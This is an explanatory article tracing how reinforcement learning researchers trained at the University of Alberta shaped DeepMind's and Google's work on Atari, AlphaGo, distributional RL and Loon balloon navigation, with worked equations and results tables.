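# Reinforcement learning researchers from the University of Alberta at DeepMind, Google and other AI companies

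## Training in reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta, 2002 to 2013

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. From the early 2000s, the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada, trained an unusually large group of RL researchers. Some of them, including David Silver and Marc Bellemare, later joined DeepMind, a London start-up that Google bought in 2014, and worked on programs that learned to play Atari games and others that beat the world's best Go players. "Alberta-trained" here describes people who studied or held a postdoctoral post at the university. It excludes professors such as Richard Sutton, who had already published his main ideas when he came to Edmonton.

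The group was small, and few AI researchers worked on RL. In *What rose from the ashes of DeepMind Alberta* (Hemmadi, 2025), Bellemare remembers people dismissing it as "the discipline that doesn't work". When a company did decide that RL would work, Edmonton was one of the few places to find people who already knew the subject, which is a large part of why it matters.

### Reward, value and the temporal-difference update

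At each step, an RL program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The return is the total reward from that step on. In tasks that never end, a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy is its way of choosing actions, and the value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under that policy.

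In Go, for example, if a program receives a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, the value of a position is the chance of winning from it. With an accurate value function, the program could play well without looking far ahead, by evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the move that leads to the best one.

The difficulty is learning the values. One way is to play to the end many times and average the results, which statisticians call a Monte Carlo method. Its estimates are right on average but noisy, because each result depends on every move that came afterwards. Temporal-difference learning does not wait for the end. It corrects one prediction with the next:

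V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and α is the step size, which sets the size of each correction. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, plays a move, and reaches a position it values at 0.8. No reward has arrived, so r = 0, and γ = 1. The bracket comes to 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With α = 0.1, the program's new value for the earlier position is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.53. The 0.8 is itself an estimate, and possibly a bad one. Using it adds bias but reduces noise, and the estimates still converge to the true values if the program keeps one value per state, visits every state infinitely often, and uses suitable step sizes.

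Storing one value per state works for a small maze, but full-size Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰ positions. Silver (2009) points out in *Reinforcement Learning and Simulation-Based Search in Computer Go* that even if a program had ten billion adjustable numbers, each would have to represent the values of some 10¹⁶⁰ positions. With function approximation, the program instead describes a state by features, such as "there is a black stone here with a white one beside it", and computes the value from a weighted sum of the features present. It then uses the temporal-difference error to adjust the weights instead of table entries. The program can therefore learn from one game about positions it has never met, though what it learns about them may be false.

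Reinforcement learning researchers in Edmonton treated the value function as central to the subject. *A Unified Framework for Learning and Search*, a set of slides by Silver, Sutton and colleagues for a seminar there, states that all efficient reinforcement learning methods use a value function as an intermediate step. Policy gradient methods, which Sutton had helped to develop, adjust the policy directly. Silver judged them typically noisier and less efficient, but granted that they converge more reliably and can handle continuous actions.

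### The teachers

Michael Bowling, one of the professors, told Business in Edmonton that the decisive moment came in 2002, when Alberta Ingenuity, a provincial body, had a fund to invest in basic science. The fund paid for the Alberta Ingenuity Centre for Machine Learning (AICML), which was renamed Amii in 2017. Amii's *Machine Learning Excellence* (2022) names the founding researchers as Randy Goebel, Russ Greiner, Robert Holte and Jonathan Schaeffer. In the center's first announcement, *Alberta Ingenuity Centre for Machine Learning*, Greiner (2002) gave the initial subjects as bioinformatics and interactive entertainment and did not mention reinforcement learning. He wrote that the center was hiring "at essentially EVERY level", including endowed chairs.

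Sutton took up a chair in August 2003. The provincial funding body iCORE supported it with a grant of $600,000 a year for five years, according to its page *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. The planned team included ten graduate students, two postdoctoral fellows and two programmers. Sutton has since told Edmonton Global that he came for "the people, the position and the politics".

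Sutton had developed his basic methods before he came to Edmonton. His original paper on temporal-difference learning, published in 1988, grew out of work at the University of Massachusetts in the early 1980s. Dyna, a design in which an agent learns from both real experience and experience it simulates, dates from 1990, when he worked at the telephone company GTE. His textbook with Andrew Barto came out in 1998, and a paper on policy gradients in 2000, during his years at AT&T. At first, Edmonton gave him students and hard problems on which to test these methods. He also developed new theory in Alberta, including a 2010 report with Hamid Maei on keeping temporal-difference learning sound when the agent learns about one policy while following another.

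Most of the hard problems were games, which the university already had a tradition of studying. Schaeffer's checkers program Chinook became world champion with an evaluation function that experts had tuned by hand over five years. In 2001, two years before Sutton came, Schaeffer and colleagues reported that weights learned by temporal differences from self-play did just as well. Michael Buro had written a champion Othello program. Martin Müller worked on Go and Ryan Hayward on Hex. According to the American Go Association, Aja Huang was a postdoctoral fellow with them by the early 2010s. His program Erica had won the full-size Go event at the 2010 Computer Olympiad. Bowling led the work on poker and was later the senior researcher on the Atari project described below.

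Csaba Szepesvári brought theory. With Levente Kocsis he had published UCT in 2006, a rule for tree search, that is, for choosing a move by exploring possible continuations from the current position. UCT treats each position like a row of slot machines. It picks the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + √(2 log N(s) / N(s,a))

where Q(s,a) is the average result of move a so far, N(s) counts the simulated games that have passed through the position, and N(s,a) counts those that tried the move. The second term grows for neglected moves, so the search keeps coming back to check on them while spending most of its time on the good ones.

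Hemmadi reports that the RL lab inside AICML had about 30 people when Bellemare arrived from Montreal in 2007 to start a doctorate. Bellemare says the university was then "the best place in the world" for the subject.

### Silver's Go program

Silver co-founded a video games company before coming to Edmonton in 2004 to work under Sutton. His 2009 thesis describes RLGO, a Go program that started with the rules, the grid of the board and hardly any other Go knowledge. The usual Go program at the time relied on thousands of patterns that experts had entered by hand, and it still evaluated positions like a weak amateur.

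RLGO's features were all the possible arrangements of black stones, white stones and empty points in every 1×1, 2×2 and 3×3 square of a 9×9 board, nearly 970,000 in total. Patterns that matched under rotation, reflection or color swap shared weights, which left 63,303 weights to learn. At most 388 features were active in any one position, so the program could evaluate about half a million positions a second. All weights began at zero. RLGO played a million games against itself, usually choosing the move with the highest estimated value but sometimes a random one, because without random moves it could keep replaying the same games. After each move, it updated the weights by temporal-difference learning.

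As a result, RLGO tended to play efficient local shapes and avoid clumsy ones, but its judgment was poor, and it would keep adding stones to a group that could not survive. Silver concluded that seeking a single evaluation function for all of Go might be futile.

The central idea of the thesis is to learn again during the game. Before each move, RLGO played thousands of fast games against itself from the current position and ran the same temporal-difference update on them, a method Silver called temporal-difference search. The full version, Dyna-2, adds together the contributions of two sets of weights, a long-term memory of what is true of Go in general and a short-term memory that corrects it for the current position. For example, a stone in the corner is usually a waste, so its long-term weight is negative. But in some positions a group needs the corner point to stay alive, and a few seconds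 of self-play from there give the corner a large positive weight in the short-term memory.

The results are Elo ratings from an online server for Go programs. A program rated 200 points above its opponent wins about 75% of their games.

| Program on the 9×9 board | Approximate Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RLGO, long-term memory with conventional look-ahead search | 1350 |
| GnuGo, with hand-made patterns and local search | 1800 |
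| NeuroGo, the best earlier program that did not use Monte Carlo methods | 1850 |
| RLGO with Dyna-2 | 2030 |
| RLGO with Dyna-2 and conventional look-ahead search | 2130 |
| MoGo and other leading tree-search programs | 2500+ |

Relearning the evaluation function before every move improved the look-ahead program by almost 800 points, though it required only a small change to the code. Silver wrote the journal version, *Temporal difference search* (2012), with Sutton and Müller, and Szepesvári edited it.

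The bottom row of the table shows that programs using Monte Carlo tree search, which stores a separate average for each position it explores, were well ahead of RLGO. The benefit of the long-term memory also shrank as the program got more computation time. RLGO used patterns no wider than three points and could misplay fights that spanned the whole board. The method also assumed a perfect simulator. The rules of Go provide one, but a robot would have to learn its own, a problem Silver explicitly set aside.

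The thesis also contributed to the bottom row through MoGo, a program that Sylvain Gelly and Yizao Wang first built at the University of South Paris. Silver and Gelly developed two extensions to it, which *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) describes in full. One of them, RAVE, estimates a move's value from all simulated games in which the player makes that move at any later point, so a handful of simulations already gives a rough ranking. The other uses prior knowledge to give new positions in the tree a starting value. With these extensions, MoGo became the first program to beat a professional in an even game on the 9×9 board. In the acknowledgements, Silver wrote that Gelly "should receive most of the credit" for making the technique practical. On the full 19×19 board, the best programs of 2009 were still at the level of a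 good club player.

### Fifty-five Atari games

RLGO could only play Go. A researcher who spends years on one game will unintentionally build that game into the program, and a good result is then weak evidence about learning in general. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) tried to make such specialization harder. Their software, ALE, turns games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, into a common test. The learning program receives the screen image, chooses a joystick action, and receives the change in the game's score as its reward. Commercial developers had made these hundreds of different games for human players, so no RL researcher could have shaped them to suit a favorite method.

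To guard against tuning, the procedure lets researchers design and adjust their program on five games, then requires them to run it unchanged on fifty others. A method that works only because someone picked the right settings for *Space Invaders* will do poorly on the other games.

Scores are hard to compare across games because one game awards points by the thousand and another counts goals. Bellemare and colleagues rescaled each result as (score − low) / (high − low), taking the two reference scores from random play, a set of simple baseline players or the competing programs. If the reference scores for a game are close together, a modest lead in that game becomes a very large normalized score and can dominate the average over all the games. The median is less sensitive to this, but it hides how a program does in its best and worst games, so the team also compared whole distributions of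 scores.

The first learners used a simple method, a close variant of the temporal-difference update that estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of features. One feature set recorded which colors appeared in which blocks of the screen, another was designed to detect moving objects, and another was read directly from the console's memory. In 40 of the 55 games, the learners did better than baselines such as pressing buttons at random or repeating a single action. In some of the others, such as *Tennis*, the best available policy was to avoid playing and so never lose a point. The team was surprised that features from memory gave no advantage over features from the screen, because the memory contains the full state of the game.

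Tree search generally outscored the learners by a wide margin, but it had the advantage of using ALE's ability to save and restore a game, which let it try out a line of play and then undo it. How a program could learn good features from the screen by itself remained an open question. DeepMind's Atari program took up this problem within a year or so. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) overhauled the test after researchers had begun to use it in incompatible ways.

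### Leaving Edmonton

Graduates of this group still had few job prospects in AI. Cameron Schuler, who ran AICML from 2010, told Hemmadi that by the end of the 2000s Edmonton was producing large numbers of AI graduates, but universities opened only a few professorships and postdoctoral posts each year, and companies in Alberta had little interest in AI. Some graduates went to Silicon Valley as ordinary software engineers, and others left technology altogether.

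Nobody seems to have counted these students, and those who left research are the hardest to trace. The University of Alberta's *Research group* page, which lists the alumni of one professor, Dale Schuurmans, gives a partial view. It covers machine learning broadly and shows later posts, not first jobs. Six people on the page took Alberta doctorates between 2007 and 2013. Four of them hold university posts and the other two work at LinkedIn and Apple, so those who finished and stayed in the field mostly did well. The page also lists four doctoral students with no degree beside their names. Two of these, Anna Koop and Leah Hackman, are acknowledged in Silver's thesis for their contributions to RLGO, and Silver cites 2007 work by Koop to support the idea that a program should adapt to its current situation. Koop later became a research engineer at Google DeepMind, and Hackman went to the university's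 Faculty of Education. Accounts of Edmonton that go from Sutton to Silver to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, omit both of them.

Brian Tanner, another of the four, studied in Edmonton from 2003 to 2010 but never finished his doctorate, and moved home to Winnipeg to run a fire-safety company. In 2012 Silver called to ask if he wanted a job at DeepMind, and Tanner declined. He told Hemmadi that many in the field had expected the start-up to be "a money pit".

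## Alberta graduates at DeepMind and the Atari and Go programs, 2010 to 2017

According to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Goes to Alberta For First International Lab*, Sutton met Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg at a conference in Geneva in 2010, before they founded DeepMind, and became their first scientific adviser. "He saw our potential and encouraged us from day one," Hassabis later told the University of Alberta.

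Silver had known Hassabis for longer, because the two had founded the games company Elixir Studios before Silver went to Edmonton. According to *AlphaGo*, Ryan Hayward's course notes at the University of Alberta, Silver consulted for DeepMind from its start-up days and became its full-time head of reinforcement learning in 2013.

Volodymyr Mnih took a master's degree in Edmonton in 2008. *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*, which he wrote with Szepesvári and Audibert, is about how a program can determine when it has drawn enough samples. His work in Edmonton had little to do with games or neural networks. He learned about neural networks at the University of Toronto, where he took his doctorate under Geoffrey Hinton and trained networks to find roads in aerial photographs. Hemmadi reports that Mnih and Silver were already at DeepMind when Bellemare arrived in September 2013.

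Marc Lanctot's Alberta doctorate was on sampling methods for large games with hidden information, such as poker, according to Maastricht University's *Marc Lanctot*. Aja Huang came to Edmonton with a doctorate from Taiwan, and one of his supervisors had been Rémi Coulom, an inventor of Monte Carlo tree search, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Shih-Chieh Huang*. In Edmonton he worked on Go programs and on MoHex, which plays Hex. Müller lists him among his former students and staff in the University of Alberta's *Current Research Group Members*, with the dates 2011 and 2012 and the description "AlphaGo lead programmer". Hado van Hasselt, another DeepMind researcher, had been a postdoctoral fellow under Sutton.

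In July 2017 DeepMind said that "nearly a dozen" Alberta graduates had joined it, and Hassabis told Bloomberg that about a dozen worked there. The company had also helped pay for doctorates at the university's machine learning lab. With so few people, any large Alberta influence on DeepMind had to come from their positions and projects.

### How DQN learned to play Atari games

The first of these projects was the deep Q-network, or DQN. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested it on seven games from the Arcade Learning Environment in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). DQN learned its own features from the screen, which the Edmonton learners could not do. Its neural network estimates Q(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible from then on. A program that knows these values can take the action with the highest one.

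DQN shrinks each screen image, removes the color and crops it to 84×84 pixels. The network receives the last four images together, since a single image of *Pong* does not show which way the ball is moving. Its first layers are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image and can recognize the same shape wherever it appears. These layers feed 256 more units, and the network then outputs an estimated Q for each joystick action. During training, DQN acts at random at first, then increasingly takes the action with the highest estimated Q, but it still makes one move in ten at random to keep exploring.

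To learn from a move, DQN compares its estimate Q(s,a) with a target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

As before, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. If r = 1, γ = 0.9 and the best action in s′ has an estimated value of 5, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the network's estimate for the current action was 5, DQN adjusts the weights to reduce the gap of 0.5. When the game ends, the target is r. DQN thus applies the temporal-difference idea to actions. Because the target uses the maximum, the program learns the value of its best action even when it makes a random move.

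This procedure can become unstable with a neural network. Consecutive images are almost identical, and the program's own behavior determines which images it receives next. If moving left looks best, most of the new data will come from the left side of the screen. DQN therefore uses experience replay, storing up to a million recent frames and making each update from 32 stored steps picked at random. This breaks up the runs of similar images and lets the program learn from the same step many times.

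The target is also a problem because it depends on the network being trained, so every update to the network also changes the target. The 2015 version of DQN added a target network, a copy of the main network that is refreshed only every 10,000 updates. The copy supplies max Q(s′,a′), which keeps the targets fixed between refreshes.

In the 2013 results below, the "best earlier learner" column gives the higher of the scores from two methods that Bellemare and colleagues in Edmonton had published.

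| Game | Random play | Best earlier learner | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the earlier learners in all seven games, even though those learners used features that people had designed for Atari screens. It beat the human expert in three games but was far behind in *Q\*bert*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*, which require longer plans. The expert's score was the median after about two hours of play, so it was not a very high standard.

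The team used the same network and settings for every game, except for one setting in *Space Invaders*. DQN normally processed every fourth frame, but at that rate the game's blinking lasers were invisible, so the team used every third frame instead. During training, the team also counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1. This let it use one step size for all the games, but it meant DQN could not distinguish large rewards from small ones.

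The 2015 paper in *Nature* extended the test to 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that DQN did better than earlier learning methods in 43 of them and reached over 75% of a professional tester's score in more than half. In *Breakout* it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks. Performance fell sharply when the team switched off experience replay. The learning method was the same for all 49 games, but DQN had to start from scratch on each one. A few games remained very hard for years. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success on a set of 57 Atari games to 2020.

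### Which parts of DQN came from Edmonton

Most of DQN's learning algorithm came from elsewhere. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan published Q-learning in 1992, and Long-Ji Lin used experience replay for robots in 1993. Kumaran and Hassabis describe replay as inspired by the hippocampus, a part of the brain that reactivates recent experiences during rest, but the 2013 paper cites only Lin for the idea. The convolutional network followed the image-recognition work of Hinton's group in Toronto, and DQN used that group's code to run the network on graphics chips.

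Mnih and colleagues name neural fitted Q-learning, which their co-author Martin Riedmiller published in 2005, as perhaps the most similar earlier method. It already held the old weights fixed while fitting the network to its targets, an idea close to the target network. Mnih and colleagues started from TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s. TD-Gammon used Sutton's temporal-difference learning, but a decade before Sutton moved to Edmonton.

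Edmonton's clearest contribution was the test for DQN. In the 2013 paper, DeepMind's team used the Arcade Learning Environment, its frame-skipping technique and its way of scoring programs, and compared DQN with learning programs from Edmonton. Bellemare had been at DeepMind for only three months when the paper came out and was not one of its authors, though he was an author of the 2015 paper. He calls his software the benchmark "that launched deep reinforcement learning". He is not a neutral judge, but the 2013 paper mostly supports his claim, since without the software DeepMind would have had to build its own test and would have had few results to beat.

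In Edmonton, Maei, Szepesvári, Silver, Sutton and others had addressed instability by developing gradient temporal-difference methods, which provably converge in some settings where ordinary temporal-difference learning can fail. DQN did not use these methods. Mnih and colleagues cite the work but note that nobody had yet extended it to choosing actions with a neural network. They had no proof that DQN would converge, but it did not diverge in any of their experiments.

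Hemmadi describes DQN as a combination of reinforcement learning from Alberta and neural networks from Toronto. This description fits the careers of Silver and Mnih, but it gives Alberta too much credit for the algorithm.

### AlphaGo's networks and search

Go had a longer history in Edmonton. Müller's group had built much of Fuego, an open-source program that beat a top professional on the 9×9 board in 2009. According to Müller's 2017 University of Alberta slides on computer Go, programs before AlphaGo had strong search and useful knowledge for selecting moves, but learned knowledge was "considered hopeless for position evaluation". Silver had also doubted in his thesis that a single evaluation function could cover all of Go.

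Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) presented AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. The program used two kinds of network. One kind, the policy network, gives each legal move a probability. The team first trained it to predict human moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. It was right 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier system. The team then trained a second version by having it play earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and adjusting its weights to make winning moves more likely. This version beat the first in more than 80% of their games. Without search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program.

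The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When the team trained it on whole human games, it memorized the results, because successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same outcome. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the stronger policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. This brought the error to 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

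During a match, AlphaGo combines the networks in a tree search. In each simulated game, it goes down the tree by choosing the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where u(s,a) is proportional to P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is now the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through move a, N(s,a) is the number of times it has tried the move, and P(s,a) is the policy network's probability for the move. As in UCT, the bonus shrinks as the search tries a move more often. After nine tries, it is a tenth of its initial size. Unlike UCT's bonus, it is larger for moves to which the policy network gives a higher probability. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a fast game played out to the end. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

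Averaging the two evaluations worked better than using either alone. The search also did better with the policy network that imitated people than with the stronger one that had learned from self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a wider range of good moves, while the self-play network concentrates on a single best one.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games in a tournament against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by 5 games to 0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan won two of five faster, informal games, according to Hayward's notes. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had not predicted.

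### AlphaGo's debt to Edmonton

Coulom, and separately Kocsis and Szepesvári, had published Monte Carlo tree search in 2006. Szepesvári then taught in Edmonton, but the method was already public and programmers in several countries were improving it. Several groups, including one in Toronto, had trained programs to predict human moves. Two researchers in Edinburgh published a deep network for the task within weeks of DeepMind's. The self-play training used policy gradients, which Ronald Williams had introduced in 1992 and Sutton had developed further at AT&T.

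Researchers in Edmonton have a better claim to the idea of guiding the search with a learned value function. Silver had worked on this since his doctorate, and he and Gelly had used learned values to give new positions in the tree a starting estimate. Markus Enzenberger, a programmer in Müller's group from 2002 to 2009, had published a neural network for evaluating Go positions in 2003. But Nicol Schraudolph, Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski had made an earlier attempt in 1994.

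AlphaGo used few of the methods from Silver's thesis. Its value network learned from final results instead of temporal differences, and Hayward notes that it did without RAVE, the shortcut that had helped MoGo. The aim of the thesis did carry over, as did people from Alberta. The AlphaGo paper credits eight people with building the search, three of them trained at Alberta: Silver, Huang and Lanctot. It credits twelve with building the neural networks, of whom only Silver and Huang were trained there.

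Citation counts make the debt look larger. In *Deep minds master the game of Go*, the University of Alberta counted 14 publications by its researchers and alumni among the paper's references. Müller put the share at over 40% in Vice's *An Alberta AlphaGo Pioneer Is in China to Watch the AI Wallop*. But counting by author can include work done elsewhere, such as Sutton's paper from AT&T and DeepMind's own Atari paper. Müller himself said DeepMind had "greatly surpassed" the earlier efforts. DeepMind also had far more computing power. The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, while Fuego had won its 2009 game on a machine with 80 processor cores.

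### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without any human games. The program received only the positions of the stones, with no features designed by people. It had one network instead of two, and it no longer played fast games to the end to evaluate a position (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

AlphaGo Zero starts with random weights and plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. The search produces a set of move probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's own first guess, p. After the game, the program also knows the result, z, which it can compare with the network's forecast, v. It then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

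(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes bad forecasts of the winner, the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better move probabilities to match.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that after three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. It used four of Google's specialized AI chips, while its opponent used 48. The score does not show how much giving up human games helped, because the network had also changed. A newer design from image recognition added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added about 600 more.

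AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but with human games and hand-designed features. After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11. The team also trained a copy of the smaller network only to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

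AlphaGo Zero was closer to Silver's thesis than DeepMind's other programs from this period. Like RLGO, it learned only from the rules and self-play. But its search permanently improved the network, while the corrections from RLGO's search lasted only for the game in progress. Silver told the University of Alberta that AlphaGo completed 12 years of work he had started as a student in Edmonton.

### Games as tests, and one method for many tasks

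By 2017 DeepMind researchers typically used games to develop and compare their algorithms, according to the University of Alberta's *DeepMind is ready and set to GO*. Researchers in Edmonton had done the same for decades, but Hassabis did not need to get the idea from them. He had been a chess master as a boy and a professional game designer in his teens, and Silver had made video games with him before either worked on AlphaGo. Nothing in the record shows that DeepMind would have avoided games without its Alberta graduates.

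There is stronger evidence that Alberta influenced how DeepMind used the Atari games. The 2013 paper credits its scoring and evaluation to Bellemare and colleagues. The 2015 paper used a version of the Edmonton team's rescaling, with random play scored as 0% and a professional tester as 100%. Like the Edmonton team, DeepMind ran one method with fixed settings on many games. However, Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had independently come to a similar view in his doctoral work in Switzerland, which defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Edmonton software gave DeepMind a practical way to test for the general ability he already wanted.

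Go fits this pattern less well because the first AlphaGo was specialized for the game, with features for captures, ladders and the like. Work on Go also lacked united support in Edmonton. Silver recalls that the head of the department there told him to drop computer Go because it was too difficult.

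## Google Brain and DeepMind's Edmonton office, 2017 to 2023

In 2017 Bellemare moved from DeepMind in London to Google Brain, Google's own AI research group, in Montréal. That summer he and two DeepMind colleagues had published a method that changed what DQN learns about future rewards.

### Learning the whole spread of rewards

If one action brings a sure reward of 5 and another brings an even chance of 0 or 10, DQN would give them the same value, because both average 5. In distributional reinforcement learning, the program learns how likely each possible return is, so it can tell the two actions apart.

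Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, started from this equation:

Z(s,a) = R + γZ(s′,a′)

Z is the return, which varies by chance, and Q is its average. R is the reward, and the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. Their program, C51, uses DQN's network but outputs 51 probabilities for each joystick action instead of one number. Each is the probability of a fixed return, and the returns run from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4.

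To learn from a move, C51 takes the distribution for the best next action, multiplies each possible return by γ and adds the reward. Say r = 1, γ = 0.9, and the best next action has an even chance of 0 or 10. DQN, which uses only the average of 5, would have a target of 5.5. C51's target is an even chance of 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 or 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Since 1 is not one of the 51 fixed returns, C51 splits its probability between the two nearest, 0.8 and 1.2, which get 0.25 each. It then adjusts the network to reduce

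−Σ mᵢ log pᵢ

where the mᵢ are the target probabilities and the pᵢ are the network's own.

C51 still chooses the action with the highest average return. Bellemare and his co-authors were therefore surprised that learning the rest of the distribution made any difference, but the difference was large:

| Result on 57 Atari games | DQN | C51 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, as a share of the human score | 228% | 701% |
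| Median score, as a share of the human score | 79% | 178% |
| Games in which the program beat the human score | 24 | 40 |

The mean can mislead because a single game can shift it a lot. The team first reported 1,010%, then corrected it because they had let games of *Atlantis* run past the usual 30-minute limit. That one game accounted for the whole 309-point difference. The median did not change, and C51's was only slightly higher than the 172% reached by the best comparable program, a DQN variant with two other improvements.

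It is less clear why the method helps. The team gave the example of a moment in *Space Invaders* when firing too early loses the game. C51 gave the firing actions a substantial probability of a return of 0, while an average would have blended losing and surviving into a return that never occurs. The distribution may also be easier for a neural network to learn. The team proved that, for a fixed policy, repeated exact updates make any starting distribution converge to the correct one. When the program keeps changing its policy to pursue the best action, the averages still converge, but the distributions may not.

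*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the benefit of the distributional approach in deep reinforcement learning as hard to dispute, but notes that theoretical reasons for it are scarce. The paper leaves open whether simpler tasks benefit too. According to *Learning to Play*, Dabney and colleagues later found a similar pattern in the dopamine levels of mice, which led to the hypothesis that the brain also represents future rewards as a distribution.

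Only part of this work came from Alberta. Neither Rémi Munos nor Will Dabney, who contributed equally with Bellemare, trained there, and mathematicians had studied the distribution of returns since the 1970s. But the team tuned and tested C51 using the procedure that Bellemare had helped design in Edmonton. They also suggested that C51 might benefit from learning many predictions at once, citing Sutton's group among others for the idea.

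### Removing the reward for memorization

The Atari console had no source of randomness, so in almost every game the same actions from the start led to the same result. A program could therefore score well on the Atari test by memorizing a sequence of button presses, without learning to respond to the screen.

Marlos Machado, then a doctoral student in Edmonton, and co-authors including Bellemare and Bowling demonstrated the problem with a program they called the Brute. The Brute keeps a tree of the sequences it has tried and the points each one earned. It repeats the best sequence so far, occasionally making a random change that might do better. In an earlier test, it had outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

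Their remedy was "sticky actions". At every frame there is a 25% chance that the console ignores the program's new action and repeats the previous one. A memorized sequence soon goes wrong, but a program that reacts to the screen can correct itself. The team ran the Brute and DQN with and without sticky actions, for 50 million frames each:

| Game | Brute, fixed game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, fixed game | DQN, sticky actions |
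|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute beat DQN in *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*. With them, the Brute lost more than 60% of its score in every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%, evidently because it had learned more than a sequence of moves.

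Other researchers had tried different remedies. DeepMind's team had started each test game with a random number of idle steps, but the game is still predictable after that, so programs like the Brute continue to do well. Another remedy replaces some actions with random ones, but in *Q\*bert*, a single wrong jump can send the player off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, the program can cancel a jump by sending a new command before the player lands on the edge.

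Machado and colleagues also objected to a common way of reporting results, in which researchers tested a program repeatedly during training and published its best score. This hides cases where a program learns a good policy and then loses it, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. They proposed reporting the average over the last 100 games of training instead. The C51 scores above are best scores from repeated tests. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos also ran C51 with sticky actions, and it still beat DQN. The median improvement was 21.5%, on a scale where random play scores 0 and DQN scores 100.

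### Steering balloons in the stratosphere

Bellemare and Machado next worked together on a problem outside games. Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used balloons to provide internet access from the stratosphere, about twice as high as passenger planes fly. The balloons had no engines and could only rise, sink or stay at the same height, so they had to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. The goal was to keep each balloon within 50 km of a point on the ground.

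A balloon measures the wind only where it is, and forecasts for other heights are often wrong. Sinking requires a pump, which runs on solar power by day and batteries by night. With three choices every three minutes, there are 3⁹⁶⁰ possible sequences of decisions over two days. Loon's engineers had spent years refining their own controller, StationSeeker.

Bellemare, Machado, Loon's chief technology officer Salvatore Candido and five colleagues replaced it with a neural network trained in simulation, and published the work in *Nature* in December 2020 as *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*. They trained the network with a successor to C51, which Bellemare had developed with Dabney, Munos and Mark Rowland. C51 learns the probabilities of a fixed set of returns, whereas the newer method learns the returns that go with fixed probabilities, so nobody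 has to choose a range such as −10 to 10 in advance.

The simulated balloon received a reward of 1 for each step within 50 km and gradually less as it drifted further away, adjusted for power use. Loon's flight records covered too few situations, so the team took historical winds from a global weather dataset and added random variations. The controller also received an estimate of how uncertain each wind forecast was. According to Candido's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), training used tens of millions of simulated flight hours.

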